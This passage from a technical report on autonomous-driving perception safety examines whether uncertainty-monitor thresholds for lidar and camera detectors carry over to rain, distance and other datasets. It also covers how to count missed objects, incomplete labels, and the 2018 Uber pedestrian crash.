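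If developers assign frames to the selection and test data at random, neighbouring frames end up in both, and the test partly repeats the selection. Assigning whole sequences prevents this, but counting frames still overstates the evidence. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025), a study of datasets under ISO/PAS 8800, describes another common violation of independence, which is using data only from the same streets, weather and traffic. It cites work on map-building networks that performed significantly worse in places absent from the training data.

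Even sequences may not be independent, because several nuScenes scenes can come from one continuous drive, with the same vehicle, day and weather. A developer who needs 667 independent sequences in rain cannot get them by cutting one rainy afternoon's recording into 20-second pieces. If each rainy day yields ten sequences that differ enough in street, traffic and rain intensity, collecting them takes 67 rainy days.

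## Testing the monitor in rain, at distance and in other places

Recording on 67 rainy days is expensive, so developers have good reason to ask whether a threshold selected in dry weather also works in rain, without collecting new data. The guarantee in Learn then Test is not enough to show this, because it covers only conditions like those of the calibration data. If the error among accepted detections is 0.5% in dry weather, it could be 0.5%, 5% or 50% in rain, and the dry recordings would look the same in all three cases. Some statistical methods can extend a guarantee to other conditions, but each requires some knowledge of the new condition.

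### What reweighting and bounds can restore

Conformal prediction turns a model's output into an interval with a chosen probability, say 90%, of containing the truth. It assumes that the data are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order does not change how probable they are. The error on the next frame is then equally likely to take any rank among the calibration errors, so it has a 90% chance of falling within the smallest 90%. If the calibration frames are dry and the next frame is wet, its error will tend to rank near the top, and the 90% probability no longer holds.

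Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed how to repair this when only the inputs change. Each calibration error counts in proportion to

*w*(*x*) = (probability of input *x* in use) / (probability of input *x* in calibration).

They tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, each described by five numbers. Across 5,000 random divisions of the data, intervals designed to contain 90% of the true values contained 90.2% when the inputs did not change and 82.2% when they did. Reweighting raised coverage to 90.8% with the true ratio and 91.0% with a ratio estimated from unlabelled inputs.

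Three of the method's requirements are difficult to meet in perception. One is that inputs seen in use must also occur in the calibration data. If those data contain no rain, weighting cannot make up for it. Tibshirani and colleagues ran into a mild version of this problem. One of their estimators sometimes gave a probability of 1 that an input came from the new distribution, which made the input's weight infinite, so they had to cap the estimate.

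The relation between input and correct answer must also stay the same, and the ratio *w*(*x*) must be known or well estimated. For a detector, these two requirements are hard to meet together. If *x* is the whole laser scan, the relation may well hold in rain, but nobody can reliably estimate a ratio of probabilities over tens of thousands of points. Reducing *x* to a score and a distance makes the ratio easy to estimate, but detections with the same score may be correct less often on wet roads.

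Reweighting also reduces the effective sample size. Suppose 950 of 1,000 independent calibration frames are dry and 50 are wet, but the vehicle will drive in rain half the time. Each dry frame gets a weight of about 0.53 and each wet frame a weight of 10. The effective sample size, usually calculated as the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, is then about 190 frames instead of 1,000.

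Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, dropped the assumption that only the inputs change. They fix the weights in advance and bound how far the coverage, the probability that the interval contains the truth, can fall:

loss of coverage ≤ Σ *w*(*i*) × *d*(*i*) / (1 + Σ *w*(*i*)).

Here *d*(*i*) is the total variation distance between the distributions of the data before and after the new frame and calibration frame *i* swap places. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the frames are independent and the distributions of frame *i* and the new frame differ by a total variation distance of *t*, then *d*(*i*) is at most 2*t* − *t*². With equal weights and *t* = 0.02 for every calibration frame, a 90% interval contains the true value at least 86% of the time.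 With *t* = 0.5, the guarantee falls to 15%.

Unequal weights help if some of the data resemble the new condition. Suppose 800 dry frames differ from rain by *t* = 0.5 and 200 frames come from rain. With equal weights, coverage could fall by 60 percentage points. Giving each dry frame a weight of 0.01 limits the fall to 3 points, but the 800 dry frames then count as eight, so the result depends almost entirely on the rain data.

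The bound is more useful for slow change than for sudden change. Barber and colleagues tested their method on Australian electricity data, giving more weight to recent observations. Coverage of the ordinary intervals fell far below 90% for a long stretch, while coverage of the weighted ones stayed close to 90%. A lens that ages over two years is a similar case, because last month's frames resemble today's. The method helps less when a vehicle drives into a cloudburst, because it has no recent frames of heavy rain.

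They also proved a tighter bound that compares only the distributions of the model's errors, which may differ much less than the raw scans do. But developers need labelled errors from rain to estimate that difference in rain, and with those they can test the threshold directly.

### The applicability test

Patel and Jung ran such a direct test in an October 2026 preprint. Their detector is an ensemble of four PointPillars networks, which group laser points into vertical columns before searching them for objects. The networks share one design but were trained with different random seeds. Patel and Jung trained one ensemble on KITTI and another on nuScenes. Each ensemble reports a car only if at least three networks place overlapping boxes on it, and it reports the average of those boxes.

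Two indicators measure the uncertainty of each detection. The spatial indicator is one minus the average overlap between pairs of boxes, so overlaps of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 give 0.2. The existence indicator is one minus the average confidence of the four networks, counting a network without a box as zero. If three networks have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and the fourth has no box, the indicator is 0.4. The monitor rejects a detection if its indicator exceeds the threshold.

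The study compares near with far detections on each dataset, clear weather with rain on nuScenes, and KITTI with nuScenes. The boundary between near and far is the median detection distance, about 35 metres on KITTI and 21 metres on nuScenes. The rain data consist of 24 daylight scenes whose descriptions contain the word "rain", which may mean a downpour or just a wet road. The comparison between datasets is a control, because the sensor, the country and the trained detector all change at once.

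For each pair, Patel and Jung selected a threshold in one condition and used it unchanged in the other. They used separate test data to calculate a 95% interval for the false acceptance proportion in the second condition. If the whole interval lies within the limit, the outcome is "applicable", and if it lies entirely above the limit, the outcome is "not applicable". If the interval includes the limit, for example 6% to 14% around a limit of 10%, the outcome is "not determined". A fourth outcome, "no threshold selected", means that even the strictest candidate threshold failed in the original condition.

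Before computing any outcome, they recorded the error probability of 5%, the conditions and the limits in a dated file. Without such a record, a developer could try many limits and report the one that worked. The three target limits were 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. They added exploratory limits of 5% and 10%, which are not safety targets, to see where the test would reach a decision.

#### Outcomes when each frame counts as independent

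When it counted frames, the test reached a decision in 168 of 240 outcomes. The 240 outcomes repeat the same transfers with different indicators, limits and five random divisions of the data, so they amount to far fewer than 240 separate findings. The data held too few frames to select a threshold at 0.1% or 0.01%.

At the 1% limit, only the spatial threshold that Patel and Jung moved from nuScenes to KITTI failed on all five divisions. Two transfers between distances failed on some divisions, and no transfer between clear weather and rain failed on any. At the 10% limit, thresholds moved into far distance or into rain failed on at least four of the five divisions for at least one indicator. Thresholds moved in the opposite directions always passed.

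The false acceptance proportion rose from 0.09 in clear weather to 0.17 in rain when the existence threshold was kept at the value selected for the 10% limit in clear weather. AUROC, which measures how well an indicator separates correct from wrong detections, went from 0.844 to 0.856, so an engineer who checked only AUROC would have concluded that the monitor worked at least as well in rain. The small rise in AUROC is not evidence that the monitor worked better, because it comes from 24 scenes and one division of the data, without a confidence interval.

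The transferred thresholds that met the 1% limit also discarded most of the correct detections, keeping at most 29%. Thresholds selected in the same conditions kept a median of at most 33%, so the transfer was not the main cause. These percentages count only cars that the ensemble had already detected. On nuScenes the ensemble detected 39.8% of the annotated cars, so keeping 29% of those would leave the planner with about 12% of the annotated cars.

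#### Outcomes when each recorded sequence counts once

Frames from one sequence are not independent, so Patel and Jung repeated the analysis with one value per sequence. Only 5 of the 240 outcomes were then decided, because there are far fewer sequences than frames. All five were "applicable" on nuScenes at the exploratory 10% limit, and none was at a target limit. Selecting a threshold at 1% takes at least 299 independent sequences, but the nuScenes validation set has 150, and each test part contained only 9 to 12 rain scenes. Twelve scenes without an error could show only that the error in rain is below about 26%.

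Neighbouring frames ended up in both the selection and the test data, which could have caused the failures counted in frames. A further run kept each sequence in one part of the data but still counted frames, and the failures that had appeared on at least four of the five divisions did so again. This rules out the random division as their cause, but the stated error probability still does not hold. These failures give an assessor good reason to test a threshold in rain and at distance, but they should not be used as measured rates for another vehicle.

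The study is also limited to one network design, one object class and one way of estimating uncertainty. The nuScenes networks had only about half of their planned training. Some detections counted as wrong may be real cars that the annotators left out. The rain scenes also differ from the clear ones in location and traffic, so rain may not have caused the extra errors. The pair of counts is the more general result because it applies to any developer who treats frames as independent evidence.

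### Four ways a threshold can fail

Patel and Jung distinguish four changes that can push a threshold over its limit. One is that the indicator can become worse at separating correct from wrong detections, as happened at far distance, where fewer laser points land on each car.

Wrong detections may also become more common. In rain their share of all detections rose from 33% to 42%. For a threshold that keeps 80% of correct detections and lets through 10% of wrong ones, this rise alone would increase the error among accepted detections from 5.8% to 8.3%. This case is what statisticians call label shift, in which the mix of outcomes changes but each outcome looks the same as before. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) credits Podkopaev and Ramdas with a study of reweighting for label shift. To use reweighting, developers would first have to find out how common wrong detections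 are in the new condition.

Indicator values may all shift together, which makes the old threshold too loose or too strict. The spatial indicator separated correct from wrong detections better on KITTI than on nuScenes, but all its values were lower on KITTI. A threshold that let through 8% of wrong detections on nuScenes let through about 25% on KITTI. Shifted values can also cause failures in conditions that look easier. On nuScenes, one threshold set at far distance and applied at near distance failed at the 1% limit on three of the five divisions, although a smaller share of the near detections was wrong.

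Finally, the wrong detections may be spread differently across frames, which matters because the false acceptance proportion gives each frame equal weight. This proportion rose from 0.09 in clear weather to 0.17 in rain, while the share of all accepted detections that were wrong rose only from 0.12 to 0.17. The difference arose because, in rain, more of the wrong detections were in frames with few accepted detections.

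| Change | Example | Does AUROC show it? | Effect of a new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker separation | KITTI, near to far: AUROC fell from 0.915 to 0.845. | Yes | It can meet the limit, but with lower retention. |
| More wrong detections | nuScenes, near to far: the share of wrong detections rose from 19% to 51%. | No | It can meet the limit, but with lower retention. |
| Shifted values | nuScenes to KITTI: the median spatial indicator of correct detections fell from 0.23 to 0.12. | No | It compensates for the shift. |
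| Different spread over frames | Clear weather to rain: the false acceptance proportion nearly doubled, while the overall share of wrong detections rose by less than half. | No | A stricter one may meet the limit, at some cost in retention. |

A shift in indicator values is the easiest change to detect on the road, since a vehicle can record these values without labels. Patel and Jung propose to examine a check for such shifts in future work. It would probably have detected the difference between the datasets. In rain, however, the medians of the existence indicator moved by at most 0.03, so a check on typical values might well have raised no alarm even though the error nearly doubled.

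### Keeping a separate account for each condition

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) shows where results for single conditions fit in a safety case. Its template begins with a limit on the probability that a perception error causes a crash. It then splits this limit by hazardous pattern, such as missing an oncoming car for several frames while waiting to turn left. For each pattern, separate claims limit how often the situation arises, how often the detector produces the pattern and how often the pattern leads to a crash. Another claim is that the list of patterns for that situation is complete.

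The rate of each pattern then splits by conditions that affect only perception, such as lighting or rain:

P(pattern) = Σ P(pattern | condition) × P(condition).

These steps are deductive, so if the claims at the bottom are true, the limit at the top follows. Only the claims at the bottom rely on uncertain inference from test data, and a test of the monitor in rain would supply one of the terms there. The formula also separates the detector's error rate in rain from the share of driving in rain, which varies from city to city.

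#### Counting found and missed people

Herd and colleagues show how much variation a single average can hide. They trained YOLOv12, a recent camera detector, on BDD100K, a large and varied American driving dataset, and counted how many of the annotated people it found.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% |
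| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% |

The estimate for fog comes from only 22 people. Even if all 22 were independent, a 95% interval would run from about 8% to 45%. The whole interval is below the average, so the weakness is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Herd and colleagues conclude that the result would justify either keeping the vehicle out of such conditions or first collecting more data in them.

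The method adds the equivalent of two imaginary observations to each situation, normally one success and one failure, which has a large effect where data are scarce. The test set contained one truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. The method estimates that the detector finds 33% of such trucks, with a doubt of 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. An assessor should read this as "unknown", because the only success counted in the 33% is imaginary.

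Wrong weather labels do more damage. Herd and colleagues moved part of the clear-day evidence into the fog category to imitate a faulty weather classifier, and the estimate for fog rose quickly. By their formula, moving 1% of the clear-day observations would raise it from 25% to about 51%. These errors are unsafe because observations from common, easy conditions get counted as evidence for rare, difficult ones. A developer who relies on counts per condition should therefore check the labels of the rare conditions by hand.

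Herd and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the method. It gives a missed pedestrian two metres away the same weight as one on the horizon, and it never discounts old evidence, even if the detector's performance has drifted. The number of situations also multiplies with each added factor, so most situations would soon contain almost no data. The counts describe only the detector, so they cannot show whether a monitor's threshold still works in fog.

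#### Learning which conditions to exclude

Developers usually choose the conditions by hand. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, instead learned them from the detector's errors. Their fuzzy monitor sorts images into overlapping groups by weather, scene, time of day and image quality, with a readable rule for each group. It formed ten groups from 6,127 BDD100K images and marked two as unreliable. One was clear nights on city streets with a particular combination of low brightness and contrast. They wrote these two groups into a formal ODD description as exceptions, and the description still covered 87% of the validation images.

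They then applied Salay and colleagues' template to one hazard, a stopped car ahead. At 40 km/h and ten frames a second, with a stopped car every 500 metres, a new one appears in about 0.22% of frames. Their upper estimate of the chance of missing such a car within the ODD was 23.2% per frame, and they assumed that every miss leads to a crash. Multiplying the two gives a crash probability of about 0.05% per frame, or about one crash every three minutes.

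That figure is far too pessimistic, because a crash in their scenario takes 14 missed frames in a row. The frame-level rate does not show how often that happens. It could be about once in 770 million attempts if misses are independent, or nearly 23% of the time if they share a cause. A safety case needs direct evidence about runs of missed frames in each condition.

Salvi and colleagues also tested the rules as a run-time monitor and compared it with other monitors, including one that raised alarms at random. Below, "safety gain" is the share of images in which the detector made an error and the monitor caught it, and "availability cost" is the share in which the monitor rejected a sound output.

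| Monitor | Safety gain | Remaining errors | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | 20.2% | 19.4% | 23.6% |
| Neural network | 3.3% | 44.2% | 5.0% |
| Fuzzy monitor | 1.8% | 39.7% | 1.4% |

The fuzzy monitor rarely disturbed the driving because it rarely reacted, and it caught only about 4% of the errors. It caught none of the errors that could have led to a collision with a stopped car. Errors remained in about 40% of the images, even though Salvi and colleagues explain the low gain by the reliable conditions inside the ODD, which leave little to improve. The gain and the remaining errors should add up to the same total for every monitor, but the totals range from 40% to 47%, so small differences between monitors mean little. The readable list of weak conditions is useful in development and for writing the ODD, but the results do not justify any credit for the monitor in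 the risk calculation.

### What synthetic weather and simulation can add

Real fog at dawn is rare, but artificial fog is easy to add to a clear image. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, compared how networks for analysing street scenes perform on artificially corrupted images and on images taken in real bad weather. They found that average performance on the two was strongly correlated, which they take as support for testing with synthetic corruptions. They also examined each type of corruption separately to see when the artificial version represents the real one.

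A correlation between errors in artificial and real rain is enough to choose between detectors, but not to show that one of them meets a limit. Suppose three detectors have errors of 1%, 2% and 3% in artificial rain and 3%, 6% and 9% in real rain. The correlation is perfect, but the detector that just meets a 1% limit in artificial rain has three times the permitted error in real rain.

Making the images look realistic does not close the gap between artificial and natural weather. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for networks that count people in crowds, adjusts its artificial rain and snow until two appearance statistics for each fall within the range measured in real photographs. According to the benchmark's documentation, this checks only those statistics, not whether results carry over to naturally captured weather. Laser scanners add a difficulty because rain changes which pulses return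 to the sensor. Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, consider real-world tests essential because sensor hardware interacts with its surroundings in ways that simulation has difficulty reproducing.

Synthetic data have an advantage over recordings because engineers can process the same scene with and without rain. Any difference in the result then comes from the simulated rain, not from another street or heavier traffic. Patel and Jung could not separate these causes in their recorded data. Engineers can also increase the rain step by step to find the intensity at which a threshold begins to fail, so they know what to record.

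Tests in synthetic rain are easy to run, and developers should treat a failure as a warning to follow up, but a pass does not replace a test in real rain. Adding a hundred kinds of synthetic rain to ten recorded sequences still leaves only ten distinct sequences, because the streets, cars and pedestrians are the same.

### What an assessor can accept for each condition

For each condition in the ODD that could affect the detector, an assessor can ask for a test of the exact threshold the vehicle will use. The outcome determines what the developers have to do next. The table follows the measures Patel and Jung attach to their four outcomes.

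| Outcome | What the developers know | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable | The threshold meets the limit in this condition, at the stated error probability. | They may use it there if enough correct detections remain and a separate target for missed objects also holds. |
| Not applicable | The threshold breaks the limit in this condition. | The supplier selects another threshold, or the manufacturer restricts the ODD or adds a measure in tracking, sensor fusion or planning. |
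| Not determined | There are too few data, or the error is close to the limit. | They record more sequences and treat the condition as not verified until then. |
| No threshold selected | Even the strictest candidate failed in the original condition. | They record more sequences there or ask the vehicle-level team to allow the detector a larger share of the accepted risk. |

Developers have to report the number of independent sequences, how they established that independence, and how many outcomes the error probability is divided among. They can record rare conditions far more often than they occur in traffic, because the test evaluates each condition separately. A threshold that passes in every weather condition also meets the limit for any mix of them, so the assessor does not have to trust a forecast of how often it will rain. This does not hold for distance, because one frame can contain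 both near and far cars.

When one threshold does not suit all conditions, the supplier can set one for each. The detected box gives the distance, but a threshold for rain needs a rain signal. A common threshold that passes in every condition needs no rain signal, but it usually rejects more correct detections. It also takes more data, because when two conditions share the error probability, selecting a threshold at a 1% limit takes at least 368 sequences in each condition instead of 299.

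An acceptable entry for daylight rain might state that the developers selected the threshold on 299 separate sequences and tested it on 400 others, all from the cities in the ODD. If no accepted detection in the 400 was wrong, the upper bound on the false acceptance proportion is about 0.9%, which meets a 1% limit. If the entry also reports 85% retention on the same 400 sequences, the assessor can ask whether the tracker copes with losing 15% of the correct detections. With 20% retention, the threshold would still meet the limit, but the assessor should refuse the claim for rain because the monitor would withhold four out of five correct detections from the planner.

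## Counting the objects that receive no uncertainty estimate

Retention covers only the objects the detector reported. A monitor could keep 85% of the correct detections in rain while the detector misses half the cyclists on the street, and the threshold would still pass. Developers therefore have to count missed objects separately. They also need to know which of these objects had an uncertainty estimate at some point, because a monitor can't act on an object without one.

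### Where an object drops out

*What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) examines the inner workings of two well-known detectors and distinguishes five ways a detector can miss an object, each caused by a specific component.

Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector, first selects about 1,000 regions of an image that may contain something and classifies only those. If none of them overlaps a pedestrian sufficiently, she is a never-proposed object, and no component computes a score for her. RetinaNet, a one-stage detector, skips the selection and classifies every box in a dense grid, or 163,206 boxes for an image of 640 by 480 pixels. Miller and colleagues consider a missing candidate far less likely in this design. But if the best box on the pedestrian scores 0.01, a monitor can hardly use that estimate to distinguish her from the thousands of boxes on empty road with much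 the same score.

Once a candidate box exists, the network adjusts its position and size, which can shift a well-placed box off the object. The classifier can score every box on the object below the reporting threshold, or give the object a high score for the wrong class. Finally, duplicate removal can delete a well-placed box because a badly placed neighbouring box scored higher.

In a crowd, duplicate removal can also delete a different person. Suppose two pedestrians have boxes of equal height, each 50 pixels wide, with one box 15 pixels to the right of the other. The boxes share 35 of 65 pixels of width, an overlap of 0.54. If the filter deletes any box that overlaps a higher-scoring one by more than 0.5, it keeps only one pedestrian, even if the scores were 0.95 and 0.94. A monitor that searches the discarded boxes for low scores would miss the other pedestrian, whose box scored 0.94.

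| Where the object drops out | Does an estimate exist? | What happens to the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No candidate box covers the object. | No | There is nothing to read. |
| Every candidate on the object scores below the reporting threshold. | Yes, a low score | The filter discards it. |
| Duplicate removal deletes the object's box. | Yes, often a high score | The filter discards it with the box. |
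| The reported box is too badly placed to match. | Yes | It reaches the monitor, attached to a box that counts as wrong. |
| The reported box has the wrong class. | Yes | It reaches the monitor, attached to a box that counts as wrong. |

Components after the detector can lose objects too. In Patel and Jung's ensemble of four networks, every merged detection starts from a box predicted by the first network. If that network misses a car, the ensemble outputs no detection for it, even when the other three networks detected and scored it. An uncertainty monitor also loses an object when it rejects a correct detection.

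### How many objects each step loses

*SparseVoxelDet* (Sadoun, Sharif and Banad, 2026) breaks down a detector's misses by cause, though for small drones rather than road traffic. The detector uses an event camera, which records changes in brightness at each pixel instead of full images. With a reporting threshold of 0.25, it missed 15,215 of the 121,982 labelled drones in 103,672 frames of validation recordings kept out of training. Sadoun and colleagues assigned each miss to a single cause, checking the causes in a fixed order.

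| Cause | Missed drones | Share of misses |
|---|---|---|
| The drone's box scored below the reporting threshold. | 10,285 | 67.6% |
| The box scored high enough but overlapped the drone by less than 0.5. | 3,304 | 21.7% |
| Duplicate removal deleted the box. | 1,319 | 8.7% |
| No prediction overlapped the drone. | 302 | 2.0% |
| Another box outranked a good one. | 5 | Under 0.1% |

A monitor that reads only finished detections would have had a score for about a fifth of the misses, those where the box was badly placed. If it could also read the stored predictions, it would have had a score for about 98% of the misses. But a monitor that searched the low scores for missed drones would also find a great many false ones, because half of the boxes that matched no drone scored below 0.078.

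Some of the 302 drones behind the 2.0% may have had a weak candidate box, because Sadoun and colleagues stored only predictions that scored above 0.05. The other shares also depend on the settings chosen. A reporting threshold of 0.05 would empty the first row, and a stricter overlap rule would enlarge the second. The second row may also contain scoring errors, because Miller and colleagues found that most apparent position errors are classifier failures, in which the detector had a well-placed box but scored it too low.

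The shares would be different on a road. The drone detector has a single class, so it cannot confuse a cyclist with a car. Its frames average about 1.2 drones, whereas pedestrians often walk in groups. Even among the drone recordings, the detector found between 52% and 99% of the drones, depending on the sequence. Miller and colleagues also found that the reasons for misses differed significantly between benchmark images and images recorded by robots.

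Road-scene studies tend to sort missed pedestrians by appearance instead of by the detection step that lost them. *Repulsion Loss* (2017), a study of pedestrians in crowds, attributes nearly 60% of the misses among partly hidden pedestrians to other people blocking the view. It also concludes that a lower threshold would recover hardly any of these pedestrians, whereas most misses in the drone count had a low-scoring detection that a lower threshold could recover. *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016) sorted 148 missed pedestrians by hand, with the threshold set to allow one false alarm per ten images. Small and partly hidden pedestrians remained the hard cases. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) defines categories for misses on CityPersons, a dataset of street scenes, and predicts more misses when other people or objects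 hide the pedestrian.

Totals alone are even less informative. Patel and Jung's ensemble matched 85.8% of the 14,385 annotated cars on KITTI, but that figure does not show whether the other 14% had low scores, lost the vote among the four networks or never had a candidate. Developers need to count their own detector's misses by appearance, to help decide which recordings to collect, and by the step at which each object was lost, to see whether a monitor could have reacted.

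### A crash in which an estimate could have existed

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber's self-driving unit killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her as a vehicle, and later also as an unknown object and a bicyclist. It tracked her until the crash but never predicted her path correctly. Streetsblog (2019) quotes the investigators as saying that the system could not predict her path because it had changed her classification several times. The design also made no allowance for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

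The vehicle was travelling at 45 mph, or about 20 metres per second, so it was roughly 100 metres away when it first detected her. A car braking firmly at that speed stops in about 30 metres. But the system did not determine that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before impact, when the braking it was allowed to use could no longer prevent one. It then relied on the operator, who had been looking down until about a second before the crash.

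The system kept tracking one object while its class kept changing, so it could have produced an uncertainty estimate. A monitor that counted class changes along each track would have registered them while there was still time to brake. To save the woman, the vehicle would also have had to slow down for any object of uncertain class that was moving towards its lane. The crash therefore does not show that an uncertainty monitor alone would have prevented her death.

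If the detector had placed no candidate on her, there would have been no track and no changing class. A monitor that checks detections would have had the same input as on an empty road. Miller and colleagues show such a case in an image from an underground robotics competition, where the detector proposed no region for the object it was supposed to find. After a crash, investigators can tell whether the detector never proposed an object or proposed it and then discarded it only if the vehicle has stored the raw candidates as well as the final detections.

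### What a stricter threshold costs

In the example of 1,000 pedestrians, the perfectly calibrated detector finds 900 and misses 100. Rejecting every box with a score below 0.9 removes 30 wrong boxes but also 120 correct ones, so 220 pedestrians are missing from the planner's input.

| Accepted scores | Wrong boxes | Share of accepted boxes that are wrong | Missing pedestrians | Share of pedestrians missing |
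|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50 | 5.3% | 100 | 10.0% |
| 0.95 and above | 20 | 2.5% | 220 | 22.0% |
| 0.99 | 5 | 1.0% | 505 | 50.5% |

Each further wrong box costs more pedestrians to remove. If a detector is calibrated, the boxes with score *p* include

*p* / (1 − *p*)

correct boxes for every wrong one. Rejecting the boxes that score 0.80 loses 4 pedestrians per wrong box, and rejecting those that score 0.95 loses 19. A threshold of 0.9 therefore makes sense only if a wrong box is at least nine times as harmful as a missing pedestrian. If developers judge a missing pedestrian to be ten times as harmful as a wrong box, they should keep every box that scores above 1/11, or about 0.09. The real ratio depends on what the tracker and planner do with a false or missing box. Calibration is useful here because it lets developers calculate the trade from the scores.

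Calibration does not help with the 100 pedestrians who had no correct box. Suppose the street had held 2,000 pedestrians and the detector had reported the same 950 boxes. It would have missed 1,100 people instead of 100, but the calibration error would still be 0 and the AUROC 0.80. At a threshold of 0.9, the monitor would still leave an error of 2.5% and keep 87% of the correct detections.

Calibration measures leave out missed pedestrians because the detector gives them no confidence score. Engineers could add them with a confidence of zero, but they would then also have to add every empty patch of road where the detector correctly reported nothing. With a million such patches, 100 missed pedestrians would raise the calibration error to only about 0.0001.

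### A second performance target

Patel and Jung point out that a missed object can be more hazardous than an accepted wrong detection. They therefore argue that a safety case relying on a rejection threshold needs a second performance target, a minimum share of annotated cars that must reach the planner. Developers can derive this minimum from the same acceptance criterion as the limit on wrong detections and test it in the same conditions with the same kind of confidence interval. Patel and Jung do not propose a value for the minimum.

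The two targets can conflict. Suppose developers require that at most 3% of accepted boxes are wrong and that at least 90% of pedestrians reach the planner. In the example, accepting every box meets only the pedestrian requirement, and the stricter thresholds meet only the wrong-box requirement. Since no threshold meets both, the developers need a better detector, another source of information or a different division of the accepted risk. If they had tested only the share of wrong boxes, they could have chosen the threshold of 0.95 and reported success.

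Showing that at most 10% of objects are missing takes fewer recordings than showing that at most 1% of detections are wrong. With a 2.5% chance of wrongly declaring success, the test for missing objects needs at least 36 independent recorded sequences, even if no object is missing in any of them. A real detector will miss some objects, and if the measured share is 5%, 221 sequences are enough by the Hoeffding–Bentkus calculation.

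Developers also have to decide which objects count. Patel and Jung counted every annotated car, regardless of distance or visibility. A product team might leave out cars too far away to affect the planner, since including them would make the target harder to meet without making anyone safer. Leaving out partly hidden pedestrians would be much harder to defend, because a child stepping out between parked cars is partly hidden at first. The team should write down its rule before testing, or it could later exclude the objects the detector missed.

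### Objects missing from the labels

Engineers count missed objects by comparing the detector's output with labels made by people, who also overlook things. If the annotators and the detector both overlook a pedestrian, the test records no error. The test records a wrong detection if only the detector finds the pedestrian.

Suppose the annotators in the example overlooked 100 more pedestrians and the detector found 20 of them. The test results still show 100 missed pedestrians and 50 wrong boxes. In fact, the detector missed 180 of 1,100 pedestrians, or 16%, and only 30 of its boxes were wrong. Developers who respond to the inflated count of wrong boxes by tightening the threshold will reject more real pedestrians.

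Sadoun and colleagues came across this effect through their own mistake. Their software had kept only one label per frame even when two drones were present, which removed 18,310 of the 121,982 labels in the validation recordings. They later scored the same boxes from a comparison detector against both sets of labels. Average precision, a summary score that falls with both wrong and missed detections, was 82.4 with the complete labels and 80.0 with the incomplete ones.

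Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, measured how many objects are missing from the labels of four widely used datasets. Annotators marked every possible object with a point over three rounds, and others then drew the bounding boxes. At least eleven people judged the class of each object. Experts separately checked a sample of images for visible objects missing from the original labels.

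| Dataset | Objects added | Visible objects missing from the original labels | Clear, larger objects missing, relative to the original number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 60.0% | 41.5% | 2.4% |
| COCO | 40.0% | 13.1% | 7.3% |
| Pascal VOC | 8.6% | 18.6% | 2.4% |
| Cityscapes | 5.1% | 11.1% | 3.6% |

The 41.5% for KITTI overstates the annotators' mistakes, because it includes regions they deliberately marked as "don't care". The last column counts only objects at least 40 pixels high whose class was at least 80% certain. On KITTI, this stricter rule lowers the missing boxes from 57.4% to 2.4% of the original number of labels, so most of the missing objects were small or ambiguous.

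With a camera whose focal length is 720 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall is 40 pixels high at about 31 metres. A car at 60 km/h needs more than 36 metres to stop, assuming a one-second reaction and firm braking. A test that excludes people less than 40 pixels high therefore excludes some people for whom the car would already have to brake.

Detectors also learn from incomplete labels. Penquitt and colleagues measured average recall, roughly the share of labelled objects that a detector finds, on the original KITTI labels and on a more complete set. The recall of YOLOv8-L, which was trained on the original labels, fell from 78.3% to 35.4% on the more complete set. The recall of Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector without such training, rose from 50.7% to 61.7%. Penquitt and colleagues suggest that the trained detectors had adapted to the original labels. A developer who trained and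 tested YOLOv8-L on those labels would have seen only the 78.3% recall.

Careful labelling can reduce the problem. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) corrected the pedestrian labels in part of KITTI, and a check of 200 images then found only two more pedestrians, against a total of 379. That is about 0.5%, but with so few cases the true share could be as high as 1.7%, so even these labels might not be complete enough to support a claim that the detector misses at most 1% of pedestrians.

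Developers can also search for missing labels by reviewing the boxes that their detector reported and the test counted as wrong. In Penquitt and colleagues' tests on Cityscapes, reviewing the highest-scoring of these boxes first worked best. At its best setting, this method found 44% of the label errors, and 28% of the boxes it flagged were real label errors. It cannot find objects that both the annotators and the detector missed.

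## Gathering evidence about missed objects from other sources

On the road, no labels show which objects the detector missed. To react to a missed object, a vehicle therefore needs another source of information, such as the detector's internal activations, the low-scoring boxes that the filter normally discards, direct evidence that a space is empty, or another sensor.

### Predicting that a frame contains a miss

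A frame-level error predictor uses the detector's internal activations to estimate the probability that the detector has missed an object in the current frame. *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) describes a recent one, Layer Feature Attention. The detector's image-processing network has four stages. The early stages respond to fine detail and the later ones to whole objects. The predictor averages each stage's activations over the image and learns how much weight to give each stage. It does not change the detector.

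To train the predictor, Keser and Knoll ran the finished detector on images it had not seen in training. They labelled a frame as an error if at least one annotated object had no detection of the same class with an overlap (IoU) of at least 0.5. This rule counts a cyclist as missed if its box is badly placed or if it has no candidate box at all, so the predictor can learn to react to objects the detector never proposed.

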